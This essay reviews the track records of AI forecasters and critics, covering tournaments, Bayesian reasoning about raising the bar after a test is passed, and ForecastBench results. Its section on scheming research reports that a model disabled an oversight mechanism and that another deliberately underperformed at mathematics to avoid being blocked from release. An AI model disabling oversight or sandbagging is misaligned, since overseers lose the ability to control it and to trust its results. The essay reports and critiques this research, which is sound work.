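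In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed Yudkowsky's record as a whole. Yudkowsky had recently written as though humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, and Garfinkel thought many people were deferring to him too much. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel recalled that around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction. A couple of years later, Yudkowsky thought his own small team might build AI smarter than people by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single small project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world without enormous computing power. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky seldom acknowledged such mistakes when he asked people to trust his judgment.

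Critics of the review objected that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of these forecasts and had since publicly repudiated much of his early thinking. They also said that Garfinkel had chosen only failures, though Yudkowsky had taken the dangers of AI seriously decades before most experts did, and that a fair review would have compared his record with those of other forecasters of the time. Garfinkel acknowledged that his list was one-sided.

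The objection about age is a good one for the nanotechnology forecast, but it doesn't apply to the 2008 debate, when Yudkowsky was nearly 30. So far, the best AI has come from companies that spend fortunes on computing power and stay within months of one another, which looks more like Hanson's picture of how progress spreads. But Yudkowsky's defenders point out that one general learning method has produced systems that do many jobs, which Hanson did not expect. Yudkowsky's claim about a sudden lead also concerned AI that can improve itself, so it may not have been properly tested yet.

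### Scheming and the apes

Researchers who fear losing control have increasingly turned from theory to experiments. Many of these test for "scheming", in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn that some of this research repeats the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

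The ape studies seemed promising at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". But the researchers had often raised the animals like children, and they wrote down impressive moments without asking how often such signs would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would act as an interpreter in the jungle, recorded every session and analyzed the results statistically. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. Funding for the ape studies collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

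Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in work on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters". When the model then learned that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It may have been protecting its goal from people or, more mundanely, following its instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same scenario without the forceful instructions and see how often the model still disabled the mechanism.

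Some studies already include such comparisons. In one, a model did worse at mathematics when it learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its release than it did without that information. Summerfield and colleagues advise researchers to use control conditions, rely less on anecdotes, and state in advance what theory and a mundane explanation would each predict. They also ask researchers to avoid words such as "scheme" or "want" where the evidence doesn't justify them.

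The comparison is limited because a careful negative result about a language model may be out of date within a year. Chimpanzees were no cleverer in 1980 than in 1970, so scientists learned something lasting about them from the work with Nim. With language models, good controls can show that a report of scheming was premature, but not that the next model won't scheme.

### Does survival count as evidence?

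The fact that AI hasn't destroyed humanity yet is only weak evidence against most warnings that it may, though people often cite it in reply. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will take over once it surpasses the best human researchers, and only a 0.5% chance in each year before that. An optimist thinks the chance is zero throughout. The pessimist would expect five years without a takeover before AI reaches that level with probability 0.995^5, or about 0.975, and the optimist with probability 1. Those five years would favor the optimist by a factor of only 1.03. If AI passes that level and humans are still in control long afterward, the factor is about ten.

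This defense works only for someone who has said where the danger begins. Otherwise a pessimist can respond to each harmless new model by placing the threshold just above it, as a skeptic might respond to each passed test with a harder one. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher is useful because outsiders could roughly tell whether a company had reached that point. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had defined the prediction more precisely and had also said what should happen along the way.

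The intermediate predictions also have to be ones that an optimist would reject. Most of the numbers that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded concern revenue, computing power and coding. Someone who expects AI to improve just as fast but remain obedient would have predicted the same numbers, so a good score on them is hardly evidence that AI will become uncontrollable. A better test would be a prediction that more capable models will work against their developers more often in controlled experiments, even after the best available safety training and when nothing in the prompt encourages it. If the rate fell steadily instead, a pessimist who had made that prediction should become less worried.

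Forecasts of what happens after AI takes over research can also be tested. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after coding was fully automated, and Lifland expected it after about two. If a company automates its coding and nothing like superintelligence follows for a decade, that will be strong evidence against both forecasts, provided that the forecasters said beforehand what sort of deliberate slowdown would excuse the delay.

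## Whose predictions about AI have been more accurate?

To compare one team's forecasts with other people's, many people have to answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. In several tournaments that did this, entrants mostly expected too little progress on AI benchmarks. People who collect predictions from interviews and social media, however, tend to find that most of those predictions were overstated.

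### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

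| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four measures, though neither group did well. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But a single mistake about the pace of AI could produce all four misses, so the evidence is much weaker than that. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a little under four to one.

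The experts' lead may not show that they understood their subject better. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million metric tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but if specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, that would explain both the AI experts' lead and the climate experts' larger error.

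Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. So although the superforecasters did poorly on the Olympiad question and the experts did better, that is not much of a reason to favor the experts' views over theirs on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

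Long-run forecasts can't be checked directly yet either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so the field can't use them to learn who is well calibrated. Part of the disagreement also comes from definitions. In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a new panel, and says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that it hopes to identify the most accurate members and see what they believe about other topics.

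### Benchmarks and everything else

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following June. The results fell well within the range he expected, at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked his own forecasts and those of Metaculus users about equal, ahead of the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about 2024, which hadn't happened yet, so Steinhardt compared those forecasts with what Metaculus users were predicting in 2023.

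Steinhardt noticed one likely reason for the superforecasters' trouble. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, and Google's Minerva model reached 50% that same summer. He thought the experts might have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. The year before, hallway conversations had led him to think that experts underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters did. He now suspected that experts do better when they have to write down a number and have something to gain from being right.

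Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money and found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, there was no sign of bias in either direction. Prieto questioned whether all the measures were relevant. The questions on computing power, for example, included one about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

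A newer survey suggests that people who follow AI closely have become better at forecasting benchmarks. Its 421 respondents, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest, predicted how AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecast of 62% for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was too low, as the result was 82%. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high, as was AI 2027's.

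Their forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Because revenue was so much higher than forecast, Prieto's results only partly support the idea that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind.

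These 421 people were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. A year of benchmark scores can't show which group is right, because someone can expect high scores and still think that automating most work will take decades.

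### Predictions that claimed too much

*2025 in AI predictions*, one of researcher Jessica Taylor's yearly reviews, gives a very different impression. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and judged that nine claimed too much. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another person predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Taylor judged that only one prediction, her own, claimed too little. She had doubted that a model would solve a certain kind of word puzzle and later wrote that she had "underestimated LLM progress".

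Taylor warns that her sample is not representative, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Her reviews are therefore good evidence that readers should discount bold short-term predictions, but they don't show that people in general expect too much of AI. A tournament also requires forecasts from participants who expect little change.

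Grading predictions only as true or false also hides how far off the wrong ones were. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor rightly graded this false. But OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof about nine months after the deadline, while Metaculus users still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved for many years. Anyone who planned around McLau's date would still have been better prepared for 2026.

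### Who writes 90% of the code?

Taylor also graded the most disputed short-term prediction of 2025. Speaking about AI's effect on jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations that March, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it. He expected that programmers would still decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

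Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code, and a picture caption changed his "may" about the following year to "will". When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Taylor called the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines was not a relevant measure.

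Amodei defended the prediction. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said that was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

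Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share might also be close to 90% if it included single-use scripts, but people don't usually count those. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check his figures. He added that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

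Amodei's original miss was fairly mild. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success by the sixth month, and so a 35% chance of missing that deadline. He guessed that Anthropic would reach the predicted level in nine to 15 months. If Amodei meant all the world's code, he was much further off. The blogger John Gruber had saved the prediction in 2025, hoping to laugh at it a year later. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 2026), he concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly been too glib.

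Amodei's defense of his prediction was worse than the prediction itself. He first limited the prediction to Anthropic and some of its partners, then to many of Anthropic's teams, without saying that the broader claim had failed. Skeptics who change their tests make them harder for AI to pass, but Amodei made his own prediction easier to meet, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to do so.

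### An audit of Ed Zitron

Grading a person is harder than grading a prediction, since someone has to decide which of the person's statements to count. Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is among the most widely cited critics of AI. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, found that many of his confident predictions had failed. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. When Google forecast that its Gemini chatbot would reach 500 million users by the end of the year, Zitron called this so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million.

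To select predictions fairly, Luu asked ChatGPT to list them without favoring failures or successes, then read the posts himself. He threw out some that ChatGPT had marked as failures, because he thought it had misread them. He also left out claims that were untestable or almost certain to be true.

That last exclusion shows how much the results depend on the scoring rules. A Reddit user had said Zitron wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had said the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Zitron was right, but Luu gave him no credit, reasoning that a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. That reasoning is sensible, though a more lenient judge could have counted the prediction as a success.

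Zitron's own choices also affect the sample. At one point he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated predictions after that. When a critic stops giving dates, readers will find fewer failed predictions, even if his forecasts are no more accurate.

Luu did the grading alone, is openly contemptuous of Zitron, and writes that his post almost certainly contains errors. A reader had already persuaded him that one prediction probably concerned GPT-4.5 and not GPT-5. These caveats don't change the verdict on the Gemini prediction, which included a number and a date. The audit is good evidence that Zitron was often wrong when he sounded most certain, but weak evidence of how often he was wrong overall. In January 2026, Zitron still called models "basically the same as they were a year ago", but according to Luu he has since admitted that they improved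 a little by the middle of that year.

### Marcus's seven out of seven

Accuracy scores can depend as much on who does the scoring as on which predictions are scored. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, according to Luu, whose own check of the same predictions found 7%. A smaller dispute of this kind concerns Gary Marcus, who wrote at the start of 2025 that his seven main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. He invited criticism from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka reversed each prediction, asked which version fitted events better, and gave Marcus 3.25 out of seven.

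| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20 qualified, judging by the computing power used to train them |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | GPT-5 didn't appear, but o1 and o3 did |
| Price wars | 1 | Too vague to judge strictly |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | 0.8 | The same few companies stayed ahead |
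| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether companies' trials count as adoption |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Whether a chipmaker such as Nvidia counts |

Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable". He was angriest about GPT-5, because he had predicted it would not appear when, he said, practically everybody thought it was imminent. He had a point, since in January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of GPT-5 appearing that year at 76%. But his prediction began with "No massive advance", and models that reason at length were a large advance. One reader observed that OpenAI could have reversed the verdict by calling a reasoning model GPT-5. A fairer score would give Marcus credit for the GPT-5 prediction and count the broader claim as a miss.

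On profits, Marcus's reading seems more natural, because he was writing about companies that build models, and most of those were losing money. On adoption, Habryka counted companies that were trying to use AI, while Marcus counted lasting use that paid off. Habryka acknowledged that someone could argue for four out of seven, or at a stretch five, and words like "modest" are too vague to allow a precise score.

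In the same review, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion. He also wrote that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared.

### The trouble with easy predictions

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. At the end of the year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Some were risky, such as his prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, which Taylor agreed was correct. Others were safer, such as his predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Three more, that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue, were nearly the same prediction.

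Getting 16 of 17 right is about what "high confidence" should mean, so Marcus seems to have judged his own certainty well. It doesn't show that he predicted better than other people, since most of his opponents would have agreed about the lawsuits. The count also leaves out his eight less confident predictions. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose to $500 billion.

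Safe predictions can improve a forecaster's record even when forecasts are scored as probabilities instead of simply counted. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a critic makes ten predictions at 99% and one fails, for a score of about 0.098. If the critic adds 90 safe predictions at 99%, and all come true, the score falls to about 0.01, although the critic has shown no more insight than before. Luu makes the same objection to counting near-certainties. Having people who disagree forecast the same questions solves this, because a prediction that both sides think nearly certain then gives neither an advantage.

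In the largest audit of Marcus, Dave Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract and score what he calls every testable claim in 474 of Marcus's posts, 2,218 claims in all. According to the project's summary, as quoted by FeedBagel, Marcus was "more right than wrong" as of March 2026. But repetition makes the problem of easy claims worse, because a writer who mentions in 100 posts that language models make things up can be scored as right 100 times for the same claim. The ChatGPT analysis sorted its evidence into 164 themes, which suggests that many of the claims overlap.

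No human checked the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage copied, Goldblatt agreed that it was circular to have a language model judge claims about language models, and said he had no "clean answer" to this. He said that the two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, but not on borderline ones. Their agreement is only modest reassurance, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The main scores came from Claude, without a published list of the evidence behind each verdict. When Goldblatt invited readers to report errors, one asked why readers should do the checking he had skipped.

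Others in the discussion objected that the project scored each claim separately. One accused Marcus of using undeniable statements, such as that language models make mistakes, to support a forecast of collapse that nobody can test. Another suggested linking the claims in each argument, so that a true premise would earn less credit if it supported a false conclusion. This would require judging whether the conclusion followed from the premise, which is harder than checking whether a model still hallucinates.

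## When is it fair to raise the bar after a test has been passed?

People who see AI pass a test they expected it to fail often conclude that the test was a poor one. Sometimes they are right, because a test stands in for a broader ability, and a machine may pass in a way that has little to do with that ability. But someone who can always blame the test afterward never has to change their mind. The problem is older than language models, and the best-known case is chess.

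### Chess without thought

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue could not play checkers, as van Gelder (1997) noted in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*.

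Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he said in a New York Times article, reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping wings. He had revised his belief about chess but not his view of thinking. He now ranked music and literature above chess, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level.

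Hofstadter had good grounds for raising the bar, because people knew how Deep Blue worked. It considered almost a quarter of a billion moves a second and had no other skill. Its design, as well as its victory, was therefore evidence that chess measured less than he had thought. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared the victory to a calculator doing arithmetic. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind.

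Van Gelder thought this kind of dismissal went too far. No machine could search every possible line of play, so Deep Blue relied on rules of thumb, refined with a grandmaster's help, to decide which lines to ignore. He credited it with real intelligence, but only within one formal system.

The higher bar was also much older than Deep Blue. In the seventeenth century, Descartes proposed two tests to tell a person from a machine. A person could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said, and could do many different kinds of things. Critics who relied on these tests in 1997 had not invented them to deny Deep Blue credit. But those critics should give today's language models a good deal of credit, since the models can converse on almost any subject and do many kinds of work.

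### The pronoun test

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010, and it was meant to be harder to trick. One of its puzzles gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small". People answer easily, apparently by using what they know about objects and containers. A program that guesses between the two answers gets half of the puzzles right.

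The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) accepted that AI had passed, but concluded that passing had not shown common sense. Davis and another of the paper's five authors had helped to develop the challenge, and Marcus was also an author. They wrote that their mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program must do so too.

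The verdict is more believable because others had questioned the test while programs were still failing it. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead engineers to "seek clever tricks" for one narrow problem. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance. After a talk in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing alone would convince them that a program was intelligent.

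The verdict also needs evidence that the programs that passed lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues cited a 2021 paper by Elazar and others, who argued that a model specially trained on pronoun puzzles may be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. They acknowledged that this argument did not cover models that solved the puzzles without such training. GPT-3 was one of those, so the case against it was weaker.

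Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the puzzles with broader tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day, so the new bar was fair in at least one respect: AI could clear it. The broader tests were harder to score, but Kocijan and colleagues warned that the easiest tests to grade are often the least conclusive.

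### What it costs to dismiss a test

After Kasparov beat a chess program in their 1996 match, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction about chess. He added that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. But he also wrote that "the essential point" would remain if a later program overcame this ability. Davis therefore counted Kasparov's victory as support for Hofstadter's thesis but would not have counted a defeat against it.

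Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, doesn't allow this. Suppose a critic gives a probability of 0.7 to the belief that language models have some lasting limit. The next model will pass a certain test with probability 0.3 if the limit is real and 0.9 if it isn't. If the model passes, the critic's belief should become

P(limit | pass) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21 / 0.48 ≈ 0.44

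A second pass should lower it to about 0.21 if the two tests are independent. If one trick is enough to pass both, the second pass adds little. A critic who stops at 0.44 after one pass and asks for another test is behaving reasonably.

Suppose the critic instead says, after the pass, that a model with the limit was just as likely to pass as a model without it. Then the pass is not evidence against the limit. But a model with the limit was also no more likely to fail, so the critic has to give up any confidence based on the earlier failures.

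That can lower the critic's confidence in the limit more than accepting the pass would. Suppose the critic first put the probability of the limit at 0.25 and raised it to 0.7 only because an earlier model had failed the same test. The table shows what the critic should believe under three views of the test. All three assume that a model without the limit passes 90% of the time.

| How often a model with the limit would pass | Belief in the limit after the old model fails | Belief after the new model passes |
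|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 80%, because tricks often work | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 90%, so the test is worthless | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A critic who decides that the test was worthless should end up less confident in the limit than one who trusted the test. A critic can stay at 0.7 only by using the first row for the failure and the last row for the pass. But a critic whose confidence rests on other evidence can reject the test and remain just as confident.

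Failing a test is sometimes stronger evidence than passing it. For example, if 99% of models with an ability would pass, and 80% of models without it would pass by using tricks, then a failure is 20 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability, while a pass is only about 1.2 times as likely from a model that has it. A critic can consistently give failures on such a test much more weight than passes. But this critic expects most models without the ability to pass, and should say so while models are still failing.

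The same reasoning applies to people who fear AI. A researcher can reasonably treat misbehavior in a safety test as a serious warning and good behavior as only weak reassurance, since a deceptive model would usually behave well when watched. But good behavior must provide some reassurance if misbehavior is to count as a warning.

### Theories that adjust and theories that predict

Bayes' rule requires the critic to be consistent, but it doesn't determine whether a new explanation for a pass is any good. The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how he revised Karl Popper's account of what separates science from non-science. Lakatos accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called this progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and at least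 some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away contrary evidence. In *Science as Successful Prediction* he wrote that a theory is acceptable only "if it leads to the discovery of novel facts".

The astronomers who saved Newton's theory by proposing a planet beyond Uranus passed this test, because they also said where to look for it. *Lakatos, Imre* contrasts them with Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century creationist who dated the creation to 4004 BC. To explain fossils that seemed far older, Gosse proposed that God had created them too. This removed the contradiction but gave nobody anything new to look for.

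In response to Deep Blue, van Gelder separated formal intelligence from common sense and predicted that common sense would be much harder for computers. That prediction held up for about twenty years. In 2016 an AI beat one of the world's best players at go, another formal game, while programs in the Winograd contest, a test of common sense, still scored close to chance. Later events counted against his claims that common sense "may well take centuries" and that machines were nowhere near holding a convincing conversation.

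Chollet also predicted that o3 would do badly on the second version of ARC-AGI, a claim that could have proved wrong but turned out right. A critic who says after each success that the model only imitates reasoning, and never says what an imitator will get wrong next, is closer to Gosse. Lakatos set no deadline for a theory to start predicting again, so no one can use his distinction to decide exactly when to give up on one.

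### "Right but early" and "it almost happened"

Experts whose predictions fail usually have an explanation. For a book published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and the stability of states. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common defenses, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock adds a third, that the prediction was "the right mistake to make".

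Any of these defenses can be true, but they are suspicious because people use them so selectively. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts often called their own failed forecasts near misses, but hardly anyone excused other people's failures that way. When Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for such defenses, the experts who explained everything by one big idea still did worse than the rest.

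Both skeptics and worried researchers have made forecasts that could be defended as "right but early". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of their dangers, once predicted that computers would replace radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links this forecast to an August article which found that AI had changed radiologists' jobs but not replaced them. Hinton may yet prove right, but hospitals that had stopped training radiologists on his advice would now be short of them. Ed Zitron, a skeptic, could use the same defense because he is reluctant to give dates. A company whose collapse he predicts could stay in business indefinitely without proving him wrong.

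Calling a prediction "early" may hide a deeper mistake, even when the predicted event eventually happens. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. It took 40 years. In 1996 Simon said he had expected programs to succeed by choosing which moves to consider, as people do, and had not foreseen how much they would gain from brute force.

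Both sides could also claim near misses in chess, and the way to check such a claim is to see what happens next. In 1996, believers in computer chess could point out that Deep Blue had taken a game from Kasparov, the world champion, and the headline in The Spokesman-Review called the match a "near win". They were right about how close it was, since Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. Doubters could then say that Kasparov had lost by only one point. Their claim had some merit too, since he drew two matches against other programs in 2003, but within a few years no person could compete with the best programs.

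### Has AI matched the superforecasters?

In July 2026 forecasters began to argue about a forecasting test that AI systems had passed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test, ForecastBench, in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who took part once, in July 2024. AI systems now answer newer questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

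In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the models. They quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up with the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two.

Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above them on market questions. This is a weaker claim than saying the systems and the superforecasters were equal, and the institute said that its human forecasts were two years old and that the results fitted parity better than an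 AI lead. Scott Alexander was less careful that month, titling a post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* although his own calculation put parity about six months away.

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues' tournament supports this objection. People who worked in teams or traded in prediction markets were about 10% more accurate than people who worked alone, and better ways of combining forecasts added about 35% over simple averaging. The best human teams can probably beat the 2024 median. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October report had made the opposite complaint, that the report unfairly compared a single model with the median of a crowd. Cassi's system now combines the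 forecasts of several models, so that complaint no longer applies to it.

Good Judgment raised its objections before the humans lost their lead. Earlier in 2026, its post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticized the old human baseline and the large number of questions about sports, weather and finance. Many superforecasters in a survey it discussed expected AI to win soon and thought the win would mean little. But in the same post, Good Judgment boasted that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions. If that lead was evidence that superforecasters were more skilled than AI, losing it is evidence that they no longer are.

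The company also suspected that the best systems were copying. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's estimate for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had followed it almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this suspicion on 527 sets of forecasts. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market estimate, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. On ForecastBench's scale, where higher is better, someone who copied the estimate would score about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying alone is unlikely to explain the system's result. The superforecasters had also seen the estimates, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

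Good Judgment's position does make the kind of prediction Lakatos wanted, that people will stay ahead if they work as a team on fresh questions. Metaculus runs roughly this kind of contest between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In July Good Judgment cited it as one that people had led "by a large margin". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that people's lead shrank from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, a lead that could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

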